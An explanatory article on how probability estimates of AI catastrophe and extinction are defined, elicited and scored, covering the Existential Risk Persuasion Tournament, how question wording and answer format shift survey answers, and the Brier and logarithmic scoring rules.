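# Scoring and calibrating probability estimates of AI risk

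## What is a probability estimate of AI risk, and what would make it right?

A probability estimate of AI risk is a number that a person or group gives for how likely AI is to cause a particular harm. The harm can range from human extinction to a break-in at one hospital's computers. Scientists, philosophers and experienced forecasters have made such estimates, and for the largest harms they differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. Describing a risk only in words can hide these differences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, notes that in May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement calling "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. They could have agreed on that wording even if one signatory put the risk at 1% and another at 50%.

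An estimate of the probability of human extinction through AI is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly someone believes that the event will happen. An insurer can calculate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past worlds with very capable AI in which to count extinctions. Giving an event a probability of 3% means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either being logically inconsistent. Logic does rule out some combinations, such as giving an event 2% by 2050 but 1% by 2100, because an event that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. But estimates of 0.1% and 40% can both meet such constraints, so choosing between them requires evidence and, eventually, outcomes.

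A probability estimate needs a definite event to refer to, and a forecast question supplies one. Such a question has written rules for what counts as yes or no, and by when. To resolve the question is to settle it by those rules. "Will AI cause a serious cyberattack soon?" has no such rules, so two honest judges could settle it in opposite ways. A usable version would specify the least damage that counts, who decides whether an AI system was responsible, and the deadline. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run a large forecasting tournament on these subjects, gives a lighter example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants forecast when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. The rules required the system to do most of the writing with minimal human input, and provided for a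 panel to judge doubtful cases. This precision has a drawback, because the event defined by the rules may differ from the event people fear. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that tidy tournament questions do not capture the messiness of real situations.

### Outcomes, harms and milestones

Estimates of AI risk cover very different kinds of events. Some are about long-run outcomes, such as extinction or mass death by 2100. These questions won't resolve for many decades, and no one would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Others are about specific harms, such as a cyberattack in which an AI model helped the attackers, or a biological incident in which a model supplied missing knowledge. Questions about these harms can have deadlines as soon as next year, and forecasters can answer many similar ones and learn how accurate they were.

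The rest are capability milestones, which are things an AI system does for the first time, such as reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They need not hurt anyone. They are relevant because arguments about the large risks depend on them. In the tournament that Karger helped to run, teams wrote down their reasons. Rose Hadshar, who summarized those reasons with the organizers, found that the main disputes were over whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time and whether it would have any plausible means of causing a catastrophe. Milestones bear on the first question and much less on the second, so a forecaster could predict the month of every milestone and still be badly wrong about extinction.

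### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to put numbers on the long-run outcomes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger leads with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists picked for their high accuracy on short-run questions in earlier, mainly geopolitical tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a very large tournament of this kind partly by moving its best performers into elite teams, according to *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Superforecasters had proved themselves on questions like foreign elections and the price of gold, over periods of up to about two years. Karger adds that most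 of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Extinction by 2100 is far outside that probability range and far beyond the two-year period.

There were 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's text reverses these two counts, but her table reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.) The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialized in AI. According to the full report, the experts who signed up cannot be taken as representative of their fields. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited the report's findings that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters,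 and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked for another revision. In the fourth, each team saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. For questions with dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters by how close their forecasts are to the median forecast of another skilled group.

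Everyone had to answer the questions about the risks themselves. *AI catastrophe* meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and *AI extinction* that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
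| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of catastrophe is five to six times the superforecasters'. The organizers had hoped that discussion would narrow such gaps. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* described the plan, the experts had knowledge and the superforecasters had skill, so the two groups "should be able to converge on good predictions". Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

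Experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same probability, about 0.004%, of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts. Karger points to this result, which counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger in their own field and the idea that superforecasters dismiss them all. For asteroids, both groups can start from a base rate, meaning a record of how often such events have happened, but there is no such record for AI. The groups disagreed much less about the technology than about its consequences. The experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

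Other analysts already rely on these forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats the XPT as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, while granting that this does not make its forecasts correct. The AI forecasts are also dated, because participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Expectations about AI have changed a good deal since then. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. The XPT medians are therefore best read as a careful record of what two groups believed in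 2022.

### One word for many events

People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about a disaster, but they seldom specify the disaster. According to Karger, the XPT's organizers found that definitions in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI causing human extinction. The organizers spent about six months on definitions and gave participants about three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant.

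The more widely circulated estimates had no common text of this kind. Hadshar compares the XPT with several of them. Toby Ord, a philosopher, published his in the book *The Precipice*; Joe Carlsmith built his from a chain of premises; Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted a survey; and Metaculus, a website, pools its users' forecasts. In a later, smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI, one group concerned and the other skeptical.

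| Who | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | An AI failure reduces the human population by more than 10% | 2100 | 3.99% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI kills one billion people | 2100 | 5% |
| Carlsmith | AI systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage of, say, over $1 trillion | 2070 | about 14% |
| Ord | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 2120 | 10% |
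| Institute's 22-person study, concerned group | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Institute's 22-person study, skeptical group | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

Carlsmith's estimate shows how easily a comparison can mislead. He gave 65% to the premise that powerful AI systems able to plan and act strategically become feasible by 2070. Assuming at each step that the earlier premises hold, he gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, 40% to it being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive ones that do, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in this way with very costly results. The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, is 0.135. Hadshar's comparison places this in the same row as the experts' 12% on the XPT's catastrophe question, which makes the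 two seem to agree even though they estimate different events. Carlsmith's estimate is for a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which need not kill anyone, and the XPT's is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Ord's event is also wider than extinction because humanity could survive in large numbers but permanently lose control of its future to AI systems. This disempowerment would plausibly count as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but it would resolve as no under the XPT's rules for AI extinction. Someone who thinks it is the most likely bad outcome could consistently hold a p(doom) of 20% and an extinction estimate of 1%.

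The period an estimate covers matters about as much as the event. The superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction is 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and just under 0.4% by 2100. In the 22-person study, the concerned group's estimate for 2100 was more than 160 times that of the skeptics. Karger reports that the same people's estimates were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, which also included an AI-caused halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

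Some estimates also depend on a condition that can go unstated. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey after the XPT gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Quoting the conditional figure as if it were unconditional therefore overstates their estimates by a factor of three or four. The follow-up also dropped the detailed definition of extinction, so this comparison is a little loose. Careful people make similar mistakes. Late in his interview, Karger recalled the XPT's figures for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for extinction from any cause.

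Forecasts of milestones have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. A reader who took both to mean "the arrival of AGI" would find a 69-year gap within one survey. Sarma and colleagues also find that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. The XPT supports this, since superforecasters and experts read the same material and their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of eight. Specifying the event removes the agreements and disagreements that arise only because people mean different things, so that one can ask whose estimate is nearer the truth.

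### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose AI has not destroyed humanity by 2101. The expert who said 3% gave this outcome a 97% chance, and the superforecaster who said 0.38% gave it 99.62%, so it favors the superforecaster by a factor of only 1.03. A catastrophe would instead favor the expert by a factor of about eight, but it would not show that 3% was right, since a forecast of 30% would have done better still. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on how scholars quantify existential risk, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". After extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

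Forecasters of ordinary events avoid this difficulty by making many forecasts. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Her forecasts have perfect calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He gives 10% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6. He is just as well calibrated, and he also has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A third forecaster sorts the days the same way he does but gives 90% and 40% instead of 60% and 10%. Her discrimination equals his, but her calibration is poor, and her probabilities add up to 60 expected days of rain when there were only 30.

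Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of forecasts, so a single estimate of 3% can be "right" only in the sense that it comes from a person or method whose forecasts on resolved questions have scored well. How much that record supports the estimate depends on how similar the resolved questions are to the unresolved one. Forecasters can build up a record on cyberattacks and capability milestones within a few years. For extinction, the record has to come from other kinds of questions, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), three months before the XPT began, that existential risk combines slow feedback on accuracy with a shortage of good near-term proxies. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the XPT's 172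 questions had resolved. They covered topics including AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen, and participants' accuracy on them was almost unrelated to how high they had estimated the risks for 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

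## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

The form of a question can change a probability estimate by far more than the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute discovered this in a public survey it ran alongside the tournament. The survey put some of the XPT's questions to 912 college graduates, who were largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the experts, since random people on the internet gave such similar answers.

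The institute then asked the same group the question in a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster.

| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | Size of the fall |
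|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The answer format changed AI's share of the estimated risk much less than it changed the size of the estimates. The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when the graduates answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. The ratio of two medians can differ from a typical person's ratio, but the graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats and almost no idea of how large any of the threats are.

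### Examples or odds?

The institute changed two things at once, so the survey can't show whether the examples or the odds format caused the fall. Separating the two effects would take four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. The institute compared only percentages without examples and odds with them. The same people also answered both times, and some may have taken a list of tiny probabilities as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

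Some evidence about the examples comes from a later survey, in which the institute cut the lowest probabilities from the list and several respondents gave the lowest number that remained. Karger told Rodriguez that these respondents may be badly miscalibrated, or may be using the smallest number listed to say that they think the risk is very low. In either case, their answers depended on where the list ended.

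The odds format may still matter by itself. One reader discussing the result on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events like elections. To this reader, "0.1%" sounds like a low estimate of extinction and "one in a thousand" like a high one, so someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would pick very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader expected the examples to explain most of the effect and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6).

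The graduates still gave small answers when answering in percentages. Their median for AI extinction was 0.001% by 2030 but 1% by 2050, a thousand times higher. That jump looks more like a switch from "practically no chance" to "a small chance" than a considered view of the 2030s and 2040s. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its research plans, describes a similar instability. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Any survey about extinction may have this effect, because it asks people to think about such an event.

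The graduates had no more evidence about AI when they said 1 in 30 million than when they said 2%, so the smaller number is not necessarily their true opinion. Karger illustrates how loosely people use percentages with an interview in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. As he recalls, she said that she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%.

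### Would experts change their answers too?

The institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters as of Karger's 2024 interview. Readers of the XPT report asked whether the experts' 3% might be an artifact of asking in percentages. An institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there, but that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities than college graduates are.

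The reader who had raised the question agreed that the effect would probably be smaller for superforecasters and experts, but was not reassured. The effect on the public was six orders of magnitude, so a smaller effect could still be enormous. The reader imagined superforecasters' estimates dropping by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. That would bring the superforecasters' 0.38% down to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% to about 1 in 330,000, and the gap between the two groups would nearly disappear. Nothing suggests that these numbers are right, but the institute had no measurement that could rule them out. The staff member's argument is also stronger for some experts than for others. Someone who has quoted the same estimate for years will probably repeat it in any format, but an AI researcher who has never had to produce one has no earlier estimate to repeat.

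The XPT's participants saw a different kind of example, a list of earlier estimates of the risk in the background material on AI. One critic counted seven estimates, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A participant suspected that many people took the estimates of about 10% by Ord and Carlsmith as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above it. This is anchoring, in which people's answers move toward a number they have just seen. Superforecasters read the same list and ended at 0.38%, so the list can explain their disagreement with the experts only if it influenced the experts more, as the critic believed. The list could explain why so many of the experts' answers fell within a few percentage points of each other. Withholding the earlier estimates from half the participants would have been an easy way to settle the matter.

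### Boxes, lines and verbal scales

Surveys also differ in the answers they allow. Respondents can write 0.0001% in an empty box, but they can't go below the lowest option in a multiple-choice question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk with seven options, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". A superforecaster at the XPT median of 0.38%, an expert at 3% and a graduate who says 1 in 30 million would all have ticked "Under 5%", and the analysis would have counted each answer as 2.5%. An audience made up entirely of such graduates would have had a mean of 2.5%, about 750,000 times the estimate they would have written in an empty box.

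Wide options also make changes look larger or smaller than they are. In the Harvard survey, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after the talk, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option, which looks like a rise from 50% to 70%, but a small shift was enough to move it across the boundary. Kestin and Soares also point out that a change of one option means about 20 points in the middle of that scale and much less at its ends.

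Answers are even harder to compare when the options are purely verbal. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, with no time limit. In a survey the same year by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 66% thought AI extinction was "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% thought it was "not at all likely" within fifty. Some of the difference must come from the time limits. Some may come from the wording of the options, because "somewhat likely" can mean 60% to one person and 5% to another who is thinking about the end of the world.

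Asking people to mark a line avoids both words and fixed steps, but it introduces its own bias. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the esophagus in which medical experts marked their probabilities on a horizontal line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were asked to put all the probabilities for one variable on the same line, and they seemed to space their marks to look pleasing. They also felt uneasy with a scale that gave them so little guidance. Such a line is unsuitable for very small risks. On a 10-centimeter line, the mark for 0.38% would be less than half a millimeter from the end, and nobody could see the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30 million.

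The same project tried two other standard methods. In the first, doctors pictured a hundred patients with certain characteristics and said how many would have some further feature. They found this very hard or impossible because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. In the second, the expert chose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known chances, and the interviewer adjusted the lottery until the expert had no preference. This took too long for a project that needed several thousand probabilities. Both methods work even less well for extinction. Experts can't draw on experience to picture a hundred worlds with highly capable AI, because nobody has seen even one run its course, and a prize for correctly betting on extinction would be worthless to the winner.

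### Years, probabilities and parts

A surveyor can ask for a date forecast by fixing a probability and asking for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance?") or by fixing a year and asking for a probability ("How likely is it by 2050?"). Both answers describe the same curve of probability rising over time, so a person with a settled view would give matching answers. AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace runs large surveys of AI researchers, has assigned respondents at random to one form or the other. Those who receive fixed years tend to give later dates for the same milestone. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from more skeptical researchers happening to get one of the forms.

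AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers also put the median date for the full automation of labor 69 years after the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should happen close together. But the researchers who were asked about labor had first thought about particular occupations, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about individual occupations, such as surgeon or mathematician, evidently makes full automation seem further away than the general phrase "every task" does. Both dates reflect views held in the field, so quoting only one leaves out the other view.

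Breaking an outcome into parts can raise an estimate as well. Kestin and Soares report that in the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI systems, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The extra words describe how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine. Outside AI, psychologists have also found that people often judge an event more likely when its description spells out some of its forms than when it names only the general category.

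Multiplying conditional steps, as Carlsmith did, tends to have the opposite effect. One XPT participant suspected that people can't picture each step properly and so drift toward 50% on all of them. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 80% to 26%. To reach one in a million over six steps, a person would have to average 10% per step, even though most of the steps sound plausible once the earlier ones are granted. The number of steps therefore strongly affects the answer, whatever the person believes. A long chain makes it hard to reach an answer near 50%, and also hard to reach one near zero if the person is reluctant to give any step less than 10%.

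### Who answers

Wording can't explain all the differences between surveys, because people chosen in different ways also respond differently to the same wording. Kestin and Soares collected three sets of responses to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and at the Harvard book talk in March 2026, 93% agreed before the talk began. Views may have changed over those years, but steadily growing concern can't explain the pattern, because the undergraduates answered after the voters and agreed far less.

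Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, moderated and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterward, and the analysis covers the 89 whose before and after responses could be matched. The question about risk came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore conditional on that assumption, which probably raised them.

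The audience's median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before the talk, so most of the gap between its final median of 70% and the AI researchers' 5% predates it. The talk raised the mean by about 6 points, mostly among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title and may have felt pressure to report higher numbers after the talk. No comparison group heard a talk from a skeptic, so the shift shows how one case, made by one of its best-known advocates, affected people who had come to hear it.

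At a meeting of people working on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100. Selection could explain such a high figure, since few people who put the danger at one in a million would make a career of preventing it. But those who study the arguments longest may also come to find them convincing, and a survey of people already in the field can't separate the two explanations.

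The XPT's experts were also a convenience sample. Karger told Rodriguez that the institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and had research assistants check which of about 500 applicants were experts. He contrasts this with AI Impacts, which invites people from a defined list of those who have published computer science papers. With such a list, a reader at least knows whom the answers are supposed to represent.

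Inviting people from a list still leaves the problem of who replies. About 17% of those invited answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Half of the respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, gave 5% or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.5%, if all the researchers who didn't reply would have given less than 5%, to 91.5%, if they all would have given 5% or more. It surely lies well inside those limits, but the survey can't show where. Critics of the high estimates think that worried researchers are more willing to reply. Kestin and Soares mention a bias in the other direction, since people who think AI will end in disaster are less likely to choose a career in building it.

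Dropout also skewed the XPT sample, since far more experts than superforecasters left before it ended. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but a small one for the medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. The institute has since preferred short surveys, including one of about a hundred specialists on nuclear risk, to four months of debate. Fewer people drop out of short surveys, but respondents have less time to notice when their answers contradict each other.

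### Asking with more care

One remedy is to let people practice on small risks whose size is known. Karger demonstrated this during his interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that deadly stings are probably more common than deadly lightning strikes and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. He said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example made her estimate both higher and more accurate, so examples of unlikely events don't always lower people's estimates.

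Karger acknowledged that one conversation proves little. Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a larger experiment on small and medium probabilities. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Such results are difficult to apply to AI because AI extinction, unlike death by lightning, has no base rate. Also, an example that improves guesses about bee stings may do so because bee stings and lightning are similar kinds of accident. Karger suggests moving towards questions like AI extinction in stages, for instance by asking for the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in 50 years' time, when the old records still help but help less.

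Comparisons can also replace numbers for part of the interview. Morris describes asking people only whether their estimate is higher or lower than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning. A reader of her post proposed having respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" or "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and then name a figure. This treats tiny probabilities the same as large ones without suggesting any one of them. The surveyor must still decide how many ranges to list, and the respondents who copied the smallest example on the institute's list would presumably tick the smallest range.

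Asking the same question in two forms exposes unstable answers before anyone relies on them. A respondent who says 2% in one form and 1 in 30 million in the other can compare the two and decide which to keep, or admit to having no view at that level of precision. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply together. Someone who puts extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider. Checks like these would have been useful in the XPT, where a participant complained that teammates gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But the checks only find contradictions, so someone who answers 2% in every format would pass them and could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

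The best-known procedure for groups is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each member of a panel gives an estimate privately, usually with reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary without names, such as the median, the spread and the main arguments. The members revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's guess from counting for more than a junior colleague's, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The XPT's stages resembled Delphi rounds, except that its participants argued with one another in teams.

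Delphi rounds address panelists' influence on each other, but not the question's influence on all of them. If asking for percentages pushes everyone's estimates upward, the median reported back in the second round will be too high. Panelists will then anchor on it, especially since it comes from the whole panel, and their convergence will look like growing knowledge. A coordinator could guard against this by asking half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds in the first round, then comparing the two medians before sending out any feedback. If the medians differed by a factor of a thousand, the panel would learn this before its estimates began to converge.

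## How do scoring rules reward honest probabilities?

People may report a probability that differs from what they believe. For example, a researcher who believes the risk from AI is 10% might say 20% because they want governments to take AI more seriously, while a forecaster at an AI company with the same belief might say 2%. If their pay or reputation depends on their score, a proper scoring rule gives both of them a reason to say 10%. It scores a forecast against the outcome so that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

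Most forecasting studies use one of two strictly proper rules, and a lower score is better on both. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

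Forecasting sites use variants of scoring rules that are easy to confuse. GJ Open, a public site run by Good Judgment, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.18 and the worst possible score is 2. Metaculus reverses the sign of the logarithmic score, so higher is better.

### Why the honest report does best

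Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on her belief *q*, so her report *p* doesn't affect it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting her belief.

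Her expected logarithmic score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when her report *p* equals her belief *q*.

Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, does not reward honest probabilities. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects an error of *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which equals *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. This is a straight line in *p*, so she minimizes her expected error by reporting 0% for any risk she thinks is less than 50% likely and 100% for any she thinks is more likely. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the chance of rolling a six, using a score equal to the probability given to the correct outcome (one minus the absolute error, so higher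 is better). Reporting the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, while reporting 5% scores 0.80.

Plain accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 49% all get the same score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score but many dishonest ones do equally well. If one of a hundred listed catastrophes happens, a person who answered 0% to everything is 99% accurate.

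### A one-in-a-hundred risk

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honest probabilities, but they penalize errors about small risks very differently. For an event whose true chance is 1%, the table shows each forecaster's score if the event happens and their average extra loss compared with someone who reports 1%.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Average extra Brier loss | Logarithmic score if it happens | Average extra logarithmic loss |
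|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000081 | 6.9 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.0081 | 2.3 | 0.071 |

If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both wrong by a factor of ten. Under the Brier score, the high forecast adds 100 times as much to the expected loss as the low one, because the added loss is the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability (9 percentage points against 0.9). Over a thousand such questions, understating the risk tenfold adds only about 0.08 to the total expected loss, less than the loss from a single forecast of 50%.

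Under the logarithmic score, the ratio is only about 5. The high forecaster still loses more because the event doesn't happen in 99 cases out of 100, and each of those cases adds 0.105 to her loss, compared with 0.001 for the low forecaster. Someone would have to report about 1 in 340,000, understating the risk more than three-thousandfold, to lose as much on average as she does.

Textbooks often describe the logarithmic score as harsh on overconfidence. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that this holds when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points. The one nearer to 50% then gets the better expected logarithmic score. With a true chance of 10%, for example, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same extra Brier loss, but their extra logarithmic losses are 0.021 and 0.011 respectively. Disputes about AI extinction, however, are mostly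 about ratios rather than percentage points. In the 1% example, where both forecasters are off by a factor of ten, even the logarithmic score penalizes the one who understated the risk less than the one who overstated it.

The weakness of the Brier score is clearest for a forecast of exactly zero. If the true chance is *q*, that forecast's average extra loss is *q*², so it beats every forecast above 2*q*. If it rains one day in ten, for example, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25%, though the first is wrong whenever it rains and the second gives some warning. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, found this unacceptable and wanted meteorologists to abandon the score. Seismologists have the same problem with much smaller probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works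 through a true chance of 0.1%, roughly what a model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. At that chance, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.3%.

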